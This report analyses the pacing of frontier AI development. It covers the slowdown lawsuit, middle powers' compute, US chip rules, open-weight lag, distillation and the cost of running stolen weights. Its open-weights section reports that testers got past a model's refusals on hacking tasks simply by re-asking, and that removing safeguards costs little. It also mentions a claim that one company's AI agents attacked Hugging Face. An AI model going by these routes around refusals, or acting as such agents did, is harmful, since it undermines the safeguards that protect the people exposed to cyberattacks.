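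On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The complaint relies on the July staff statement and the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

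The weak point of the case is that publicly supporting a proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry it out, and none of the companies has announced a joint limit on its progress. The complaint would be much stronger if they agreed on one without government approval.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new law to begin giving the public confidence in its safety work. Both can be right, because a company can admit evaluators on its own but needs an agreement with other companies to set a common speed limit.

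Congress may not grant a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. A law that limited every company directly would not require a waiver, since the companies could obey it without agreeing on anything. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation that September.

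### Would a slowdown protect the incumbents?

Critics across the political spectrum suspect that the leading AI companies want rules that keep competitors out. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to an approval process that drug companies design to be so expensive that generic drugmakers can't enter the market. Fortune (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, as saying that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

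The suspicion is reasonable, because a company in the lead gains if everyone's position is frozen. Amodei accepts that Anthropic faces a tension, since leading the field gives it more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds the field up. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Anthropic replies more specifically that the rules it supports mostly spare smaller companies. The main duties in California's SB 53, an AI safety law it backed, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic also says that its preferred form of pacing would slow only the best models and not companies that are catching up. Such a rule would reduce the leaders' advantage.

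This answers the objection that a slowdown protects incumbents, but it also lets other companies catch up by design. If the leaders slowed to 15 ECI points a year and a company 15 points behind kept gaining 30, it would draw level after a year. The rule would then have to cover that company too. A limit that applies to anyone who reaches a certain capability could cover new arrivals automatically, including companies founded after the rule was written. It would do so only in countries that enforce it.

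## Which states beyond the United States and China could reach the frontier?

A limit in American law would not bind a developer in Abu Dhabi, Seoul or Paris. So far, only companies with American or Chinese owners have built frontier models, and no other state is likely to keep pace while those companies advance quickly. But several could reach the frontier if it stopped moving. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), South Korea and France look like the strongest candidates.

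### What a state needs

A state that wants its own frontier model needs advanced chips, a lot of electricity, tens of billions of dollars, researchers who have trained large models before, and a developer that can put all of these to use. It also needs suppliers that won't cut it off.

In June 2026, American allies found out how much this last point matters. The US government told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. According to Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. *How Middle Powers Can Survive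 the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions.

A cut-off of this kind hurts a state's developers as well as its ordinary users. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment points out in *The Moonshot* (2026) that AI agents already do much of the work in a frontier laboratory, and the best agents are American. A new national project would have to rent them from its rivals until it could build its own.

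### How the candidates compare

The earlier example of a training run, with 10²⁷ operations, would take 100 days on 350,000 H100s. The table shows how long the same run would take on the chips in one known cluster, order or quota for each state. Most of the figures come from 2025 announcements, and some of the chips have not arrived yet.

| State | Chips | Time for the run now | Time for the same capability in three years | Main developers |
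|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 260,000 from Nvidia, for the government and four companies | 8 weeks | 2 days | LG, SK Telecom, Naver, Upstage |
| UAE | 100,000, G42's reported quota for one year | 5 months | 6 days | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000, Humain's US export approval | 13 months | 18 days | Humain |
| France | 18,000 in Mistral's planned data centre | 2 years | 5 weeks | Mistral |
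| Canada | 48,000 H100s, if a C$2 billion public programme bought nothing else | 2 years | 5 weeks | Cohere |
| India | 38,000 in a public programme | 2.5 years | 6 weeks | Sarvam |
| Wider EU | 24,000 in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer | 4 years | 9 weeks | – |
| Israel | 4,000 in one commercial data centre | 10 years | 5 months | AI21 Labs |
| Japan | 6,000 in the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer | 16 years | 8 months | Sakana AI, SoftBank |
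| United Kingdom | 5,400 in the Isambard-AI supercomputer | 18 years | 9 months | Google DeepMind (American-owned) |
| Russia | No reliable figure | – | – | Sber, Yandex |

Each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as 2.5 H100s in the calculation. The three-year column assumes that training efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, which would cut the compute needed for the run by a factor of about 23.

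The table's rows differ in scope. South Korea's covers a national order that five buyers will share over several years, while Britain's covers a single public machine. No row includes the compute a developer needs for experiments. Even so, the table shows that very few of these states could attempt a frontier run today, and nearly all could attempt the same run in three years.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. These counts must leave out many data centres, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents. The ratio of almost 14 to 1 between the United States and the rest of the G7 is probably more informative than the totals.

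The candidate states' models are also well behind the frontier. All six companies in Arena's top tier in March 2026 were American or Chinese, as are the seven or so companies within a year of the frontier. The best French model is therefore probably more than a year behind, and the best models from the other states are probably no closer. These estimates are based on the states' absence from the leading group, because few of their models appear in the same rankings often enough to measure a lag.

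Some national models also make their country look more capable than it is. K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi released with G42 in 2025, is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen, so its scores are poor evidence that the UAE could train such a model from scratch. In Japan, Sakana AI advertises its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" (quoted in Lawfare), but this is a marketing claim rather than a measured result.

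For some states, the main obstacle is something other than chips. France exported about 90 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 10 gigawatts (GW), which is about 20 times what the example run needs, but it lacks money on the American scale. The Gulf states have money and power but few researchers who have trained a frontier model. Britain has many such researchers, but they work mostly for Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. The British government could regulate what DeepMind's staff do in London, which gives it some influence over a frontier developer.

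Russia is the weakest candidate. Its developers cannot legally buy advanced Western chips, and China makes too few advanced chips to spare many. A Russian frontier model would probably need Chinese help, so an agreement that included China would do much to keep Russia from reaching the frontier.

### Who controls the Gulf's data centres?

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, is building a campus there that should eventually draw 5 GW. One part of it, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, was due to have its first 200 MW running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The full cluster could complete the example run in less than a month if it uses Blackwell chips.

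But the UAE will host many more chips than it controls. A 2025 agreement reportedly lets it import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. American companies were expected to get most of the rest. The first batch arrived in May 2026.

A US rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 sets out who in the UAE may receive these chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) divides the buyers as follows:

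- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces, need no licence. State-owned companies and government contractors are not covered.
- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries need no licence. They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- **G42 and Core42**, both Emirati, need no licence until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply to stay on the list, unless they have "become U.S. companies".
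- **Everybody else** still needs a licence, although the US government says it will look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

The rule does not define what it means to become a US company, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Approved buyers must still obey American restrictions on particular uses and customers, including the November rule against renting significant compute to Chinese companies.

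A restraint agreement could treat chips owned by American companies in the UAE almost as if they were in the United States, because a US law that limited OpenAI's training runs could cover its machines in Abu Dhabi as well as those in Texas. The UAE could seize the machines, and in principle it would need them for only a few weeks to train a model. But it would lose maintenance, new chips and probably American military protection, and it would still have to find people who could run the training. Seizure is therefore a danger mainly if relations with the United States have already collapsed.

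The exemption for government agencies is a more realistic route to an independent Emirati project because it has no expiry date. G42's own share is another. The United States can close both routes by changing its rule, but only for chips it has not yet shipped.

Saudi Arabia is further behind than the UAE. Its national AI company, Humain, belongs to the sovereign wealth fund and received US approval for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips in November 2025. If Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states, Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template. Saudi Arabia could then reach the UAE's present position in a year or two.

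### States that can block a frontier model

Nobody can currently train a frontier model at scale without Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese foundries, though neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is about to train one itself. South Korea has similar leverage through its memory chips. Japanese firms dominate the supply of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that coat a wafer before printing, and of the machines that apply them.

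These vetoes would take effect at different speeds, and none would stop chips already in data centres from running. If Taiwan stopped shipping processors, or South Korea stopped shipping memory, the supply of new AI chips would shrink within months. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, foundries could keep using the ones they have, although they would eventually need ASML's parts and engineers.

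The United States also has vetoes over them. ASML makes the light source, a crucial part of its machines, in San Diego, and most chip design software is American. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on the United States for their defence. They are therefore much more likely to use their position to bargain with Washington than to stop American companies from building AI.

An agreement would need these four states mainly to enforce an embargo on outsiders. The MIRI team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the United States and China the first seats on its governing council, which states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join later.

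Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers have leverage because the United States needs their help to beat China. A restraint agreement between the two superpowers would remove much of that need. Supplier states' influence would then have to come from enforcing the agreement, and they would also sell fewer chips and machines, so their governments might be less keen on restraint than their fear of AI would suggest.

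### Is this a race between two countries?

Many analysts think the United States and China will be the only contenders for the foreseeable future. They have good evidence, including the scale of US investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion in US private AI investment in 2025, and forecasts that five American companies will spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach these sums.

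*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that AI-assisted research may also widen the gap between countries. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend that middle powers compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies rather than at developing it.

Abecassis and colleagues, who include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, accept that no middle power can sustain a frontier programme alone, but argue that several could together. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so they could share the cost. The researchers expect the hardware for the leading training cluster to cost $20.6 billion in 2028 and the largest training run to cost $6.6 billion. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Any of them could complete the example run in about a year if its chips were as fast as H100s.

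They also cite talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But the 87 include people who moved to California long ago, and a heavily cited academic may never have managed a large training run. The figure counts researchers with a tie that a government could appeal to, and is weak evidence of how many would come.

The two-country view is based on who can keep up with an advancing frontier, but members of a restraint agreement need to know who could reach one that has stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next closest actor to catch up "likely in a couple of years" if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

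The efficiency trend makes that estimate plausible. After two years, the example run would need an eighth of the compute, or about 44,000 H100s for 100 days. Mistral's planned data centre would have roughly that much computing power. If experiments needed twice as much compute as the run itself, the whole project would take Mistral about ten months. It would take longer if an agreement slowed algorithmic progress or if the leaders kept their methods secret.

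If the United States and China slowed AI development without stopping it, most middle powers would stay behind them. A US–China agreement to slow down might therefore work for several years without the middle powers, but an agreement to halt probably could not.

### What a joint project would cost

Leicht has worked out what an alliance of democracies would need in order to compete at the frontier. His rough estimate is $500 billion over four years:

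- $275–300 billion for about 3 million Blackwell-class chips and secure data centres with 5–6 GW of power
- $80 billion to limit opposition at home, for example through cheaper electricity and payments to regions that host data centres
- $65 billion for staff, including about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical employees
- $25 billion to buy existing AI companies
- $25 billion to use other people's computers until the new data centres are ready
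- about $16 billion for energy, grid improvements and access to foreign AI agents

This is far more than Abecassis and colleagues' forecast for a leading cluster, mostly because Leicht's figure also covers running experiments, giving researchers AI agents, and continuing to improve for years. A single cluster might be enough to reach a given level once. Abecassis and colleagues hope better methods will cut costs, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that got fairly close to the frontier cheaply. Leicht replies that the low training costs quoted for Chinese models leave out most of the compute used to develop them. His estimate seems the better guide to the cost of competing in a race, and theirs to the cost of catching up with developers that have halted.

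Money may be easier to find than chips, because the project would buy its chips from Nvidia and the US government could forbid the sale. Leicht suggests that the members threaten to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and memory in return. But he doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Without South Korea, the members could not withhold most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

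The most likely founders of a joint project to build a frontier model are the EU, Canada and Australia. The United States could try to break up even this group by offering one member a better deal. Leicht thinks the project might release one about two years after its launch if everything went well, but he does not expect anyone to launch it.

A joint project would have a mixed effect on restraint. It would be a third power at the frontier, and in Gan's model of racing laboratories, a third competitor did much more damage than a fourth. But a dozen or more countries would share a single developer, which is easier to bind to an agreement than several national ones. Its founders might also be willing to give it up in a deal, since Abecassis and colleagues see frontier models partly as a bargaining asset for future negotiations.

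Belfield proposed in 2024 that the United States lead such a partnership itself. Allied governments and companies would move their frontier training runs into shared, secure facilities, and countries would join to get access to chips. This would reduce the number of frontier actors, and the partners could later negotiate with adversaries as a bloc. It would also require allies to trust Washington with the project, which became harder to ask after June 2026.

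### Coalitions for restraint

Middle powers could instead work together to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. They have reason to try, because they would suffer along with everyone else if a superpower lost control of such a system, and would have no defence against a superpower that kept control.

These states have more reasons to restrain the superpowers than ways to do it. They could withhold chip supplies or impose sanctions, but these would hurt their own economies first, and they cannot inspect an American or Chinese laboratory that refuses to let them in. A superpower could also buy off the coalition's members one at a time, a problem that a joint project would face too. The coalition might still raise the cost of racing enough to help a superpower government that already wanted to stop.

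A more modest plan is for middle powers to help the superpowers trust each other. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth about $10 million, suggests that they could evaluate AI independently and verify agreements as neutral parties. A country that depends on one superpower for its defence and its AI would find it difficult to be neutral, and an inspector from South Korea, for example, might not reassure China.

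Governments have so far discussed looser forms of cooperation. Tapscott (2026) recounts in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* that a group of Canadian foreign policy experts called for a "Middle Power Charter" ahead of a Canada–EU summit in Montreal. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance such cooperation. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* to plans that would secure Europe's place by tying its industry to American laboratories, which she calls "a recipe for further capture". None of these proposals would limit AI capabilities, but a group that learned to act together on access to AI could later negotiate restraint as a bloc.

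### Who could matter by 2029?

South Korea will have enough compute for a frontier run if its 260,000 chips all arrive and the buyers pool them, and several of its companies already train large models. It could also undermine an embargo by selling memory chips to anyone outside the agreement. But it depends on American protection and is unlikely to defy an agreement openly, so the members could probably bring it in early.

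The UAE has the best combination of money, electricity and chips, and friendly relations with both Washington and Beijing. Its weakness is a shortage of people who have trained frontier models, which high salaries could partly fix. The source for its chip quota is a press report, whereas its licence-free access is written into the US rule.

France could catch up if the United States and China halted. Mistral has the experience, and will soon have roughly enough chips, to reach a frozen frontier in two or three years. It would have a strong commercial reason to try, because it would then be selling the best legally available model in the world. The EU would have to decide whether to stop it, and French governments have spent years promoting Mistral as a national champion.

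Saudi Arabia and India could follow within the same period if they keep buying chips. Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain would need larger clusters, and their close security ties with the United States make them unlikely to hold out alone. The forecasts for all these states depend on continued chip sales by the United States, which it could stop as part of an agreement.

An early test will come on 6 April 2027, the deadline for G42 and Core42 to become American companies or ask the US government to keep them on its list.

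## How do open-weight models and copying help those outside an agreement?

Outsiders can avoid starting from scratch by downloading an open-weight model or training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. On most measures in 2026, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. Copying would help outsiders less if the leaders slowed down, but they could probably still catch up if the leaders halted.

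### What a download contains

An outsider can run a downloaded model privately, adapt it, build products on it and remove its safeguards. Removing the safeguards from the strongest Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in compute, according to a November report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote with the House's China committee.

An outsider who downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't get the training data, the training software or the lessons from failed experiments, all of which would be needed to build the next model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release their code and training data.

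The training run that a download replaces can be cheap. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, with about 10²⁵ operations, 1% of the frontier run in the earlier examples. Renting H100s for it at $2 an hour would cost roughly $16 million. The experiments before such a run cost more than the run itself, and an outsider that wants to go beyond V4-Pro will have to do its own experiments.

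A downloaded model can do some of that work, such as writing code and analysing results. But it will be older than the models the leaders use for it, and an outsider with few chips can run only a few copies.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They include Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, GLM from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and DeepSeek's models. American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In Europe, Mistral has released the weights of many of its models.

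In Epoch AI's latest overall measurement, which covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the world's best model by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. To calculate the lag for each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

This test is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and treated an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. If the open model's original score must be higher, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by this measure Moonshot was at least five months behind.

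Other measurements give a range of results:

- On another composite index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found in June that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.
- *How far behind are open models* gives a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers cannot practise for.
- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks. The lag was 6–10 months for most of 2025.
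- In October 2026, a cyber index listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 6–7 months behind.

The two House committee chairmen write that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had revealed five months earlier. This may be consistent with Epoch AI's index, because a model can be closer to the frontier on one task than on average across many.

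Open models' lag behind closed ones may also be shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The match took about 17 months in the era of early scaling, 8.5 months for models that reason step by step, and 5–6 months for models that work as agents. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and benchmarks can overstate open models' abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in the team's tests, but the team still prefers Fable for its own work.

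The lag in months can also shrink just because the leaders have sped up and now cover the same gap in points in less time.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation usually works as follows:

1. The developer collects a large number of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty software.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
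4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce answers like the teacher's.
5. It often adds further training in which the student attempts tasks by itself and earns a reward for success.

Distillation saves compute because the student model trains on good solutions that the teacher model may have needed a lot of trial and error to learn. The student doesn't need many of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

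A small model trained on a larger model's outputs can learn only part of what the larger model can do. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the one with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but less than tenfold. That could still shorten catch-up time a lot. In an earlier example, an outsider with a tenth of the compute it needed had to wait 27 months for better algorithms. If distillation cut the requirement to a third, it would wait 14 months. But distillation works only if a teacher model already has the capability and the outsider can access it.

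Reports of distillation have grown in scale since 2025:

- In 2025 the House's China committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.
- In February 2026 OpenAI told the same committee that DeepSeek was still taking its intellectual property, as FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) recounts.
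- That month Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.
- Anthropic has also accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).
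- In September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and said that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, as CyberScoop quotes them.

China rejects the accusations. Moonshot says Kimi K3 came from its own advances, according to AskFuzz's *China uses US AI models for military defense systems*. The counts of accounts and exchanges come from the companies that lost the data and don't show how much each student model improved.

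Distillation is hard to stop because companies that sell access to a model have to let strangers use it. Amodei has said that a company can often identify the accounts responsible only after much of the distillation has happened. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also points out that once one Chinese developer has gained capabilities this way, others can freely distil from its models.

### What happens to followers when the leaders slow down?

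If the leaders slow down, followers have fewer new outputs and papers to learn from. But the target also stops moving away from them.

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose a follower is L months behind and moving as fast as the leaders. A share s of its progress comes from them, and the rest comes from its own research, which continues at a steady pace. The borrowed part is proportional to the gap, so it shrinks as the follower gets closer. If the leaders halt but still sell access to their models, the follower catches up after

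L × ln(1/(1 − s))/s months.

If the leaders also cut off access and stop publishing, only the follower's own research is left, and it needs L/(1 − s) months. With a six-month lag, the results are:

| Share of progress from the leaders | Leaders halt | Leaders halt and cut off access | Leaders drop to half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 12 months | Gets ever closer |
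| 80% | 12 months | 30 months | Never |
| 90% | 15 months | 60 months | Never |

Gan's earlier example, in which a follower got 81% of its progress from the leader and caught up in 12 months, fits the third row.

In this model, a follower that does any research of its own eventually catches up with leaders that halt, and its dependence on them affects only how long this takes. If the leaders instead slow to half speed, a follower that gets 80% of its progress from them closes part of the gap and then stays behind. Cutting off access matters most for the most dependent followers, although it wouldn't take back open-weight models or papers that are already public.

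Nobody has measured this share well, but 2023 and 2024 provide one rough test, because the leaders' models barely improved in that period, though the leaders didn't intend a slowdown. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI spent much of those two years making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 129. The best open models kept improving, from 113 for Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023 to 133 for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. This suggests that followers can make progress even when the leading models barely improve. But OpenAI was still selling access to its models, and Meta had far more compute than most actors outside an agreement would.

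Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy everything. DeepSeek has also invented its own training methods. But several other laboratories had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, which suggests that followers learn a lot just from seeing what is possible.

Researchers could get better evidence by training the same student model twice with equal compute, once with a teacher model's answers and once without. They could also track followers' progress in the few months after a leader withholds a model. If progress slows, followers depend heavily on access, but if it stays steady, cutting them off does little to delay them.

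Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026 partly tested whether withholding a model stops others from catching up. Zhipu matched the model's ability to build exploits by September, apparently without general access to it. But Zhipu could have trained on the outputs of other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in AISI's cyber tests, was on sale from April, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

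### One release reaches everyone

A company that sells access to a model can ban a user, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. If it releases the weights, it permanently loses these options, because people keep copies on machines it cannot see.

The safeguards inside DeepSeek's V4-Pro offer little protection. When the model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. It was also cheap to use, with a long simulated attack costing about $1.19 at advertised prices, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

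Criminals already use open-weight models. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

Even under a restraint agreement, the most capable open-weight release sets the level of capability available to everyone, however many other developers hold back. Chip controls would not prevent this, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

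Releasing a model's weights creates a very large number of users but few new frontier actors, because going beyond the released model still takes compute and research. A member of an agreement could also obey its cap on capabilities but undermine it by publishing a model just below the cap. Members would need rules on releasing weights as well as on training. Their security would also matter, because a thief could take the newest model without waiting for a release.

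### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to American models at a fraction of the price, and the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models. These events prompted a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open weights, which dozens of companies signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

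The signatories argued that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also argued that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI, which warns about the risks, also needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

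In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei explained why he opposed a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. His greatest fear was an authoritarian state having the most powerful model, whether or not it published the weights. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

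He disagreed with the signatories mainly about defence. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. He wanted each model tested before release to determine whether it was too dangerous, and said the testing would have to include China to be effective.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic would gain from less distillation and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. The claim that openness favours defenders could well hold for software, which a company can patch in days, but not for biology.

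The House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, worry more about dependence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports their committees' findings that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

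*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build an American open-weight alternative. They also want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources. The ban would not stop anyone outside the United States from using Chinese models, and a strong American alternative could raise the level of AI available to everyone outside an agreement. Amodei's proposed measures on chips and distillation would lengthen catch-up time more than the other proposals in this dispute.

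China may restrict its own releases. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Anthropic observed in May that Chinese laboratories were already starting to keep their best models closed. If this continues, outsiders will have weaker models to download, but it won't put China's own developers any further behind the frontier.

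## Could stolen model weights create a new frontier actor?

Stolen weights would give a thief a frontier model immediately, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. But only a thief that already had tens of thousands of chips and a capable research team could then build better models. Theft is therefore most likely to help a state or company already within a few years of the frontier. The leading companies' defences probably wouldn't stop a determined intelligence service.

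### What a thief gets and what it lacks

A thief can do anything with stolen weights that someone with an open-weight model can do, but with a newer model. The thief also avoids the roughly $5 billion a new company would have to spend on computing power for experiments and a final training run.

Like an actor that downloads open weights, a thief would still lack most of what it takes to build the next model. It might also lack the software that runs the stolen model efficiently. Weights reveal some of the methods behind a model, but a stolen copy wouldn't include the developer's later improvements, so the thief would need its own research to improve on it.

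The leading American companies don't publish the size of their models, but open-weight developers do. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1 terabyte at one byte each. If a frontier model is twice that size, its weights would fit on one consumer hard drive.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold this model. Running it also takes memory for each conversation, so 32 is a more realistic number.

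DeepSeek has published figures that help estimate how much work those chips could do. On one day in early 2025, about 1,800 chips similar to H100s produced 168 billion tokens for its users, at around 20 tokens per second for each conversation. That is about 50 simultaneous conversations per chip. If a frontier model working as an agent needs ten times as much computing power per token, each chip could run about five agents.

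| What the thief wants to do | H100s needed | Rent at $2 an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy (about 160 agents) | 32 | $560,000 a year |
| Run 1,000 agents | 200 | $3.5 million a year |
| Run 50,000 agents for large-scale research | 10,000 | $175 million a year |
| Train a new model with 10²⁷ operations in 100 days | 350,000 | $1.7 billion in total |

These are rough estimates, and the number of agents per chip could easily be wrong by a factor of three. But the gap between the first and last rows is so large that such errors wouldn't change the conclusion that a criminal gang could afford to use a stolen frontier model, but very few organisations could afford to train its successor.

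Large-scale research falls in between. Several Chinese internet companies have bought about 10,000 chips each, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has approval to import more. The agents would also need chips to test their ideas. A thief with 20,000 chips could split them equally between running agents and running experiments, which would be enough for a small but real AI research programme.

### RAND's five security levels

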